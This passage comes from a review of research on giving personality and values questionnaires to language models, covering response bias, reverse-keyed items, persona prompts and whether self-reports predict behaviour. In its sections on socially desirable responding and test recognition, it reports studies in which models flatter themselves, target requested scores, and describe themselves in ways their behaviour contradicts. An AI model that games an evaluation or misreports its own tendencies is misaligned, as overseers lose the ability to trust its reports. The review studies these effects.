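Meyer and colleagues applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire with 60 items per trait, 40 to 60 per cent of them reverse-keyed. They had existing answers from 20,993 people and collected new ones from 56 post-trained models, 46 of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and ten proprietary. They asked each item in a fresh conversation and, unlike Contreras, took a single answer at temperature zero, so their data contain no sampling noise but also no averages over repeated replies.

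The table shows the correlations between forward and reverse means. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

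People who agree that they worry about things tend to deny that they keep their cool, whereas models that rate the first statement highly tend to rate the second highly too. Bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Leaving out the five constant models lowers the models' range only to about 78 to 87 per cent. Any noise left in the averages pulls the correlations towards zero and both sets of shares towards 50 per cent, so it would make models and people look more alike than they are.

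These shares are ratios, so they have the same weakness as reliability. If post-training had made every model equally agreeable, trait variance would be close to zero, and even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. A high share for bias therefore doesn't prove that models have no traits. But the trait estimates for individual models cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits, which doesn't fit uniform agreeableness, and their bias estimates spread widely.

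Some of the 56 models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias is not simply a habit of agreeing, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an estimate of around 10 per cent for the size of acquiescence in people. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models answering yes-or-no questions in English leaned towards "No", the opposite of acquiescence.

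Giving socially desirable answers would not produce this pattern either. A model trained to sound calm would disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", which moves the two means in opposite directions and so counts as trait. Meyer and colleagues don't know where the bias comes from, but they find that it is stable within each model, more so between questionnaires than between a questionnaire and a behavioural task. A tester therefore can't safely measure a model's bias on one kind of test and subtract it from the scores on another.

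### Why the balance of keys predicts reliability

Reverse-keyed items change how reliable a test looks when bias drives the answers. After the reverse-keyed answers are flipped for scoring, a forward item measures the trait plus the bias (θ + b) and a reverse item measures the trait minus the bias (θ − b), apart from noise. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between two items is var(θ) + var(b) when they have the same key and var(θ) − var(b) when they have opposite keys. Bias therefore raises alpha on a test with only forward items, because it adds to every covariance, while on a balanced test its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

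When respondents answer ten items from bias alone, without noise, and all ten are forward-keyed, the average correlation between items is 1 and the test looks perfectly reliable. With eight forward and two reverse items, the average drops to 0.29. With five of each, 20 pairs have the same key and 25 have opposite keys, so the average is (20 − 25) / 45, or −0.11.

To see whether real tests behave this way, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, which 1,507 people had already completed. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. Tasks can have keys too. If the risky lottery is option A in some problems and option B in others, a respondent who likes risk will switch letters, which distinguishes them from one who merely prefers the letter B. With each Big Five trait counted separately, there were 29 instruments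 in total, ranging from those with a single key to fully balanced ones.

Across these instruments, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between items in the models' answers (r = −0.95). This relationship was weaker in people (r = −0.41). For the models, instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average correlation between items of 0.61 and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. People answered less consistently than the models on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but more consistently on balanced ones.

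The pattern persisted in all ten testing conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether the researchers read its answer from generated text or from token probabilities, and whether the answer options ran in the usual or the opposite order. Difficulty with negation seems to explain little of the pattern. Many reverse-keyed items contain "not" or "don't", which language models handle unreliably, but leaving out the items with negations changed the Big Five correlations by at most 0.08.

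A high alpha from a questionnaire with mostly forward-keyed items is therefore weak evidence that models have the trait in question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* likewise treats unusually high consistency as a warning sign. About half of the statements in Contreras's original pool were reverse-keyed, but those alphas also need some caution because the scoring took each item's direction from its loading in the factor analysis, not its wording. If a lean towards one end of the scale had shaped a factor, statements with opposite meanings could have loaded in the same direction, and alpha would still have been high.

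Good reverse-keyed items take a lot of work to write and can cause problems with human respondents. Meyer and colleagues suggest the easier method of keeping the statements as they are and reversing the answer scale for half of them. Nobody has tested this yet, though several of their ten conditions reversed the scale for every item, which didn't help.

### Choosing a profile by choosing the items

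Bias also allows a tester to change a model's profile by choosing which items to include. The model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 for neuroticism on the forward items alone and, after flipping, 2 on the reverse items alone. On all 60 neuroticism items, 33 forward and 27 reverse, it scores 3.1. The tester could therefore use the same answers to describe the model as anxious, calm or average.

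Meyer and colleagues made two such profiles for each model, one from forward items and one from reverse items, using the instruments that have enough of both. The gap between the profiles grows with the size of the bias. On their index of average bias, the average person scores 0.09 and the models range from 0.15 to 0.99. Proprietary models average 0.23 and open-weight models 0.48. The index is higher for the risk instruments (0.51) than for the personality instruments (0.30), possibly because personality tests and the usual ways of answering them appear more often in training data.

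If one published study uses a short scale with only forward-keyed items and another uses a balanced scale, the same model can receive different scores even when both studies follow the default-settings procedure exactly. A team that gives every model the same forward-keyed scale will get consistent rankings, but those rankings may reflect how readily each model agrees with items rather than the trait being measured.

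### How far the result extends

Half of the 56 models had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, parameters being the numbers adjusted during training, and the largest open-weight models had 70 billion. People mostly use larger proprietary systems. The range of 81 to 90 per cent describes this collection and would probably be lower for a collection of leading models.

It is hard to say how much lower. Among the open-weight models, bias declined only slightly with size (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, none statistically significant). The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. This comparison probably makes the models look less biased relative to people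 than they are, because individual people's estimates contain noise that temperature zero removes from a model's. Forward and reverse means still correlated positively among the proprietary models, though less strongly than among the open-weight ones. But with ten respondents, any correlation below about 0.63 has a confidence interval that includes zero, and Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive.

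Testing at temperature zero may also exaggerate some differences. A model that gives 45 per cent probability to 4 and 40 per cent to 3 will answer 4 every time, while its average over many samples would fall between the two. Meyer and colleagues think that sampling would change little because the effects are so large. Repeating the forward-reverse comparison with 30 runs per item, as Contreras did, would test this.

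The equation gives each respondent one bias that shifts all answers equally, with no term for a preference for extreme or middle options. A model that always chooses the midpoint gets a bias of zero and a trait score of 3, so the method can't distinguish it from a model that really is average.

Meyer and colleagues collected their data in April and May 2026, and evidence on newer models is indirect. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July, reports that current models, including those that reason before they answer, can still be extremely biased towards "yes" or "no". It tested logical inference, not personality, and earlier research suggests that calibration can often correct this kind of bias. The stable personality scores that Fedorinina and colleagues found in November don't show that the problem has gone away, because a model that answers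 4 to every item is also stable from run to run. Researchers can detect its bias only by scoring the forward and reverse items separately.

Other research shows that models can differ in more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, exciting or moral each word is, with five repetitions at temperature 1. Wulff also co-wrote the 56-model study. With so many words, the researchers could separate a model's general lean towards high or low ratings from its reactions to particular words. These individual reactions made up 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34 per cent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. They were also consistent across scales. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual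 ratings on the other 13 than from those of other models.

Ten models therefore differed consistently from one another in ways that no general tendency could explain, but these differences were in how they rate words, not in how they describe themselves. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict any of a model's behavior.

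## What default scores say about traits and behaviour

If one model still scores higher on extraversion than another after a tester has removed response bias, calling it more extraverted requires evidence that score differences between models reflect extraversion and not something else that varies between them. The scores should also predict behaviour, so the higher scorer should write chattier, more outgoing replies. When each model is one respondent, the tester checks both with correlations across models, since a high alpha is not enough to establish either.

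### One component behind 45 questionnaires

If questionnaires measure different constructs, they should rank models differently. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including empathy, mindfulness, anxiety and values. The main prompt was neutral and didn't specify who the respondent was. For each questionnaire, they found the main dimension along which the models' answers varied and gave each model one score on it. From the resulting 50-by-45 table, they computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of columns that captures the most variance between models.

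The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance, compared with 12.0 per cent for the second. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the first component would have explained roughly 8 per cent by chance. Its absolute correlation was 0.95 with the empathy questionnaire's score, 0.94 with mindfulness and 0.93 with difficulty in regulating emotions. Squaring the empathy correlation shows that about 89 per cent of the variance between models in empathy scores lies along a dimension shared with other tests. A difference between two models' scores on the empathy questionnaire is therefore poor evidence about empathy in particular.

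The 47.1 per cent refers to the summary scores, not to the raw answers or the usual trait scores. A Big Five questionnaire contributes one score instead of five, which probably makes the tests look more alike than they are. Plisiecki and colleagues also didn't separate out the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, so some of the component may reflect a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale.

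They interpret the component as partly a readiness to claim inner experience. Models that score high on it tend to agree with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", while models that score low tend to reject them. If that is right, models should differ less when they answer as a typical human. The typical variance between models did fall by about 61 per cent when they answered this way.

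But asking for a typical answer could make replies to any question more uniform. That can't be the whole explanation, because disagreement shrank by a larger proportion on some items than on others. On hearing a voice in one's "mind's ear" while reading, models varied about 13 times as much under the neutral prompt as under the human one. When the researchers split the models into random halves, the items with the largest reductions were similar in both halves (an average correlation of 0.58). However, those items include being curious and being persistent, which hardly require an inner life.

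Plisiecki and colleagues then weighted each model's neutral answer to each item by how much disagreement on that item had shrunk. The resulting score correlated with the component at 0.86. This correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because the score and the component come from the same neutral answers.

Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much inner life a person claims by agreeing with the item and how flattering the item is to that person. Items that claimed more inner life correlated more positively with the component (standardised coefficient 0.23), and more flattering items correlated more negatively (−0.41). Models that score high on the component therefore tend to agree with claims of inner life and, more strongly, with unflattering descriptions.

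Together, the six ratings explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly, and in which direction, items correlate with the component, so most of that variation remains unexplained. The figure describes variation between items, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between models comes from claims of experience and social desirability.

Part of the unexplained variation may come from the direction of the answer scales. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations belong to one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose published answer scale runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the analysis kept that order, a low number meant agreement with "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", and the item's correlation has the opposite sign from what its wording suggests.

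### Socially desirable answers

Comparing forward and reverse items counts socially desirable answers as part of the trait, so removing response bias this way leaves them in the scores. The ranking of models would not change if they all inflated their agreeableness equally, but the component suggests that some do this more than others, which would make the ranking misleading. Contreras cites earlier research in which Big Five scores moved by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the desirable end as models saw more of the questionnaire, with larger shifts in more capable models. Asking each item in a fresh conversation gives a model fewer clues that it is taking a personality test.

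Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far such answers can move a score. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles. Each character took the test twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary seven-point scale, scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

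The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to indicate which fitted better and by how much. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format was somewhat worse at recovering the characters' assigned profiles, but it also produced half as many answers.

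These models were playing characters, and half the time they were explicitly instructed to make a good impression. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can flatter itself on an ordinary rating scale, and that a different format can prevent most of this. It doesn't measure how much self-flattery affects scores at default settings.

### Recognising the test

Popular questionnaires are widely available online, often with their scoring rules, so they are probably in the models' training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in 21 models, using four questionnaires. When shown an item and a list of the attributes the questionnaire covers, the models nearly always identified the right one, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on average. Guessing would score about 0.2 on a Big Five test. When told to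 aim for a particular score on an item, the models missed by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by only 0.10. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

Some of this is reading comprehension, since anyone who understands English and knows what extraversion means can match it with "Is talkative". The evidence that models remember the exact items is weaker. When models were given a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked to reproduce the item, their answers were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 did much better than most, and it correctly filled in a missing keyword 79 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 39 per cent. Overall, the signs of prior exposure were strongest for a 44-item Big Five inventory and Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, two of the tests researchers use most.

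A model that can identify what a questionnaire item measures and how each answer affects the score can produce almost any profile on request. This doesn't mean that it targets a score without being asked, but its default profile may reflect the kind of self-description that post-training rewarded. Some researchers therefore infer values from free text instead of questionnaires, while others write new items.

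### A questionnaire written for language models

The most direct test of a default score is whether it predicts behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to 12 open models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the models' profiles were coherent but did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks.

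Big Five scores could fail to predict a model's behaviour for at least two reasons. The Big Five may be the wrong traits to measure in language models, in which case even accurate answers would reveal little about how chatbots differ. Or a model's descriptions of itself may be uninformative whatever traits they cover. To distinguish these explanations, Contreras kept the ordinary five-point agreement scale but replaced the human traits with behaviours that vary between models. If the new items had predicted behaviour, the choice of traits would have been the likely cause of the failure.

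The pool contained 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Factor analysis of the statements gave five factors, made up of 100 statements:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring replies and engaging with the request
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
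- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and acting cautiously
- Boldness: giving original, confident and opinionated replies
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The factors were almost identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with similarities of at least 0.957. Both halves used the same 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently across runs, but not that a new set of models would produce the same factors. The alphas of at least 0.93 have the same limitation.

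For the behavioural test, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that let models show these tendencies. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model can give with or without strong opinions. Each model answered every request five times, producing 2,500 replies. Three language models acting as judges rated all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

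| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and model judges | People's ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain such a low correlation. The reliability of people's ratings of each model ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across factors, which would still allow a maximum correlation of between 0.55 and 0.78. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, and people and judges agreed on it more than on any other factor, so the models clearly differed in how cautious they seemed, but their self-reports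 didn't reflect this. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below the average model on guardedness in its self-report, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 per cent of the maximum that the noise in the ratings allows, but the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), and may capture unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of help, better than it captures length.

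The results make it unlikely that human vocabulary alone explains the gap, but they leave other explanations open. Ranking the models by their choices in the 60 scenarios gave an order unrelated to their ranking from the statements, with an average correlation of −0.07 for the same behaviours. A rating scale may therefore elicit a way of answering that doesn't carry over even to another kind of question about the same behaviour. Twenty requests may also be too few to bring out some tendencies. With only 25 models, the study could miss moderate relationships for individual factors. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

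### Why agreement with model judges can mislead

Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had used only model judges would have reached a different conclusion, because a correlation of 0.53 looks like good evidence that the self-report is valid.

One explanation is that self-report, people and judges all reflect the same quality with different amounts of noise. Suppose their correlations with that quality are a, h and j, none of them negative. The correlation between self-report and people is then a × h. Multiplying the other two correlations gives

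(a × j) × (h × j) = a × h × j²

Since j² can't exceed 1, this product can't be larger than a × h. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3. The observed value of 0.18 is lower, which suggests that self-reports and judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

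Response length and formatting don't explain the link between self-report and judges' ratings. The correlation was 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them and for exclamation marks. The link may arise because similar post-training shapes both how a model describes a helpful assistant and how another model recognises one. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal a shared preference of this kind, since the judges would still agree with one another.

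### Asking about the behaviour itself

The gap might close if the questions matched the behaviour more closely. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reworded questionnaire items as statements about giving advice and used a language model to turn each one into scenarios. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. For each of 25 models, the researchers compared its agreement with the statements to the advice it gave. They used only scenarios on which people were divided, because when nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, the advice is weak evidence of a model's general tendencies.

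All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast depends partly on how tempting the scenarios make that option, since a rating of 3 out of 7 and a rate of 55 per cent are in different units. For comparing models, it matters more that self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, assertive or empathetic advice.

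Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reports matched behaviour more closely when the questions asked about intentions in a specific task. For example, before a card game that measures risk-taking, they asked about the intention to "flip cards carefully". Two other tasks tested sycophancy (giving in to social pressure) and honesty about confidence. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these self-reports had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across the three tasks, compared with only 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. A low correlation for broad traits is to be expected, because even in people they rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviours, compared with about 0.47 for stated intentions.

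In a shared conversation, though, the model's answers to the questions are part of the text it continues during the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while for honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive relationship between answers and behaviour. On a fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, the more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were in both conditions.

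These correlations come from about 54 administrations per model, with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts. Each row of data is one administration, as in the hybrid stance. The correlations test whether one model's statements and behaviour rise and fall together, and a model can pass this test even if its scores don't show how it compares with other models.

Asking a question may also change what a tester wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes to read particular states, such as happy versus sad, from the internal activity of eight small open models. They took readings before and after asking the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. Where ratings and readings had a significant positive relationship, the earlier readings explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings and the later ones 13.6 per cent. A question about the length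 of the previous reply shifted the internal state just as much as a question about feelings. The models rated momentary states, not lasting traits, but a personality item also interrupts ordinary conversation with a request for a number.

### Stable differences without self-description

The models still differ from one another. People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models in Contreras's study behaved, so a good questionnaire could have found differences. The word ratings collected by Kriegmair and Wulff, which involve no self-description, are further evidence that models differ.

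On average, the ten models' agreement about each word accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance, and individual models' reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9 per cent. In simulated data without such reactions, the same analysis never produced an estimate above 0.033 per cent for their share.

Kriegmair and Wulff compare these reactions to the way people respond differently to the same situations. Two people can be equally anxious on average even if one dreads exams and the other dreads parties. A questionnaire score that averages over situations would miss this difference, and the word ratings are meant to capture something like it.

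Inferring personality from these word ratings is a large step. Rating the word "party" differs from deciding how to act at one, and the result is a pattern across thousands of words, not a level of extraversion or agreeableness. The models differed most in how masculine or feminine they rated words, which may reflect associations in each model's training text more than anything resembling temperament. A direct test would check whether models that rate words for dangerous activities as unusually exciting also give riskier advice.

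## One model as many role-played respondents

Researchers can get a table of scores from one model by having it answer a questionnaire as many different characters. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this with each of 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

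### How 50 biographies become 1,250 respondents

The model receives one questionnaire item at a time, inside a prompt with five parts:

| Part | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | 1 | "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description:" |
| Biography | 50 | "I swim often. I run track. I wear glasses all day. I take medication." |
| Item instruction | 5 | "Reflecting on the statement," |
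| Item | 419 | "I am the life of the party" |
| Answer format | 5 | "please rate how accurately this describes you on a scale from 1 to 5", followed by the meaning of each number |

The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is one complete prompt. The biographies come from PersonaChat, an existing dataset of conversations. Most of them mention jobs, hobbies and families but not personality, though one character is "usually very shy". Combining every biography with every item instruction and every answer format gives

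50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 profiles

Each profile answers all 419 items, which makes 523,750 answers per model. Of the items, 300 come from an IPIP Big Five questionnaire, 44 from the Big Five Inventory, and 75 from 11 scales for related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. The researchers always recorded the model's most probable answer, so the scores contain no sampling noise.

A profile works like a participant number. The swimmer, combined with the third item instruction and the first answer format, takes every test, and all the scores go in the same row. The researchers can then correlate any two tests across the 1,250 rows. Repeated runs at default settings don't allow this, because the twelfth run of one test has no connection to the twelfth run of another.

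### What reliability and validity mean across characters

With characters as respondents, alpha measures whether answers to a scale's items change together when the character changes. If a biography raises the model's answer to "I am the life of the party", it should also raise the answers to other forward-keyed extraversion items and lower the answers to reverse-keyed ones. Serapio-García and colleagues required alpha and two other reliability coefficients to be at least 0.70.

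Convergent validity requires the two Big Five tests to rank the characters similarly. The researchers correlated the two scores for each trait and looked for an average of at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, they compared these correlations with those between different traits, such as extraversion on one test and agreeableness on the other, ignoring minus signs. The average gap had to be at least 0.40. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the average correlation was 0.90 for the same trait and 0.39 for different traits, a gap of 0.51.

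The table shows ten of the 18 models. Base models have only been through pre-training, while the others have also had instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same trait, two tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
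| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. Llama 2 70B and Llama 2-Chat 70B are the same size, but only the chat version gave answers that varied consistently with the character. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better.

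Response bias alone can't explain the high alphas, because this questionnaire has a fairly even balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items. But each trait has 60 items, and a test that long can have a high alpha even without strong agreement between items. By the standard formula, an average correlation of only 0.13 between items gives an alpha of 0.90. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.97 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.35.

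GPT-3.5 Turbo passed on reliability and convergent validity but not on discriminant validity, because different traits correlated 0.55 on average. Its characters may have differed partly in how admirable they were overall, with the sociable ones also coming out as kind, organised and calm. The threshold for discriminant validity is fairly lenient, since GPT-4o passed with an average correlation of 0.42, while the Big Five correlate only weakly in people.

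The evidence for criterion validity comes from the 11 additional scales. In people, extraversion correlates with positive emotion; agreeableness with low aggression; conscientiousness with valuing achievement, conformity and security; neuroticism with negative emotion; and openness with creativity. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced these correlations. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with achievement values, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security.

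Serapio-García and colleagues counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the human one. But a correlation well above the human one can also mean that the characters are caricatures, for example if every conscientious character is devoted to rules and success. The same characters also filled in the 11 scales themselves, so the results show that a character's answers are consistent with each other, but not that it behaves accordingly.

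### Fifty characters or 1,250

The design only partly fits the population stance, because the wording changes along with the biography. Each biography fills 25 rows, one for every combination of item instruction and answer format. Two pairs of biographies are also nearly identical. One pair describes the same pizza lover, Tom, with the sentences in a different order.

Serapio-García and colleagues treat the changes of wording as a built-in check on robustness, which they partly are, since alpha would have been low if rewording the prompt had scrambled the answers. But a wording effect can also look like a difference between characters. If one answer format makes the model sound more extraverted on every item, scores on the extraversion items rise together in the rows with that format, which increases alpha. The researchers also wrote matching formats for the different tests, so the same effect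 could raise the correlation between two tests.

The duplication also reduces precision. A correlation of 0.90 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.91 with 1,250 independent respondents, and 0.83 to 0.94 with 50. The effective sample size is somewhere between the two, and probably closer to 50 if rewording changes little. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in an appendix, where they say that copying characters with changed instructions doesn't create enough random individual variation for a conventional factor analysis.

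Averaging the 25 rows for each biography before calculating anything would remove most of the wording effects and leave one row per character.

### Steering a character towards a profile

The biographies make the characters differ but don't specify how extraverted each one should be, so researchers can't use them to test whether the model hits a target level. To measure steerability, Serapio-García and colleagues added descriptions built from 104 adjectives, most of them in pairs of opposites such as "silent" and "talkative". Qualifiers like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" turn each pair into a scale of nine levels. At level 4 for extraversion, the character is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on, and at level 9 it is extremely extraverted, energetic and talkative.

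The researchers steered one trait at a time, setting each of five traits to nine levels. They combined these settings with 50 biographies to create 2,250 respondents, all with the same item instruction and answer format. This part of the study is therefore a purer example of the population stance than the 1,250 profiles.

Steerability depends on both whether scores rise with the requested level of a trait and how far they move. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, so asking for more of a trait reliably produced more of it. The size of the change varied much more between models. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score went from 1.07 at level 1 to 4.98 at level 9, nearly the whole five-point scale. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose only from 2.37 to 4.12, although its rank correlation was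 0.92. Llama 2-Chat 7B's neuroticism score rose even less, from 2.97 to 3.50. A researcher who reported only the rank correlation would miss that some models can't play extreme characters.

Steering one trait should also leave the others unchanged. In one 62-billion-parameter model, openness stayed near 3 while prompts changed the other four traits, but conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat when prompts targeted other traits.

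Setting each of the five traits to extremely high or extremely low at the same time was harder. The 32 possible combinations, each paired with 50 biographies, made 1,600 respondents. The best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness now shifted only from 2.88 to 3.52.

Some of this success is close to following instructions, because the researchers matched the adjectives to the narrower traits the questionnaire measures. A model told that it is extremely talkative can easily infer that it should agree that it talks to many people. To check for effects outside the questionnaire, the researchers had the largest model in each family write social media posts as the same 2,250 characters, and a separate program estimated personality from the text. Questionnaire scores correlated 0.67 on average with these estimates,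 compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

The prompt told the model how extraverted to be in both tasks, and the characters ranged from extremely low to extremely high extraversion, which pushes correlations up. The result is good evidence that persona prompts affect writing as well as ratings, but it doesn't make the questionnaire a better predictor for models than for people. To show that the questionnaire adds information beyond the prompt, researchers would have to compare characters with the same requested level and check whether those who score higher also write more extraverted posts.

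Assigning a personality to a model can change its results on capability and safety benchmarks as well as its style. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) studies these changes in benchmark results using similar prompts.

### Giving characters coherent values

Values offer a stricter test of coherence because Schwartz's theory predicts which ones should go together. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1, under five kinds of prompt.

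Strictly speaking, each row was one administration of a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. This version splits his ten values into 19. Each model took it 300 times with each prompt, and all the items went into one conversation.

The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four added a name, a set of demographic details, a short persona the model had written earlier, or a "value anchor". A value anchor is an instruction to answer as a person with one priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws", without specifying the other 18 values.

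The researchers compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They used a method that places the 19 values on a flat map, with values that rise and fall together across respondents close to each other. People's answers produce roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. After rotating and shifting each model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, the researchers added up the squared distances between matching values, so a lower number means a closer match. These are the results for four of the models at temperature zero:

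| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Name | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Demographic details | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Model-written persona | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Value anchor | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Value anchors gave the best match in this condition and in nearly every other. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and values on the opposite side scored lowest. So a model told to be ambitious also scored higher on power and lower on concern for other people's welfare, although the prompt mentioned neither. Only Gemma 2 9B departed noticeably from this pattern.

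With the basic prompt, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent values. The inconsistent answers support this conclusion, but the repeated answers don't, because a person who took the test 300 times in a row would also give nearly the same answers each time. Those 300 sets of answers wouldn't form a circle either, because the circle describes differences between people.

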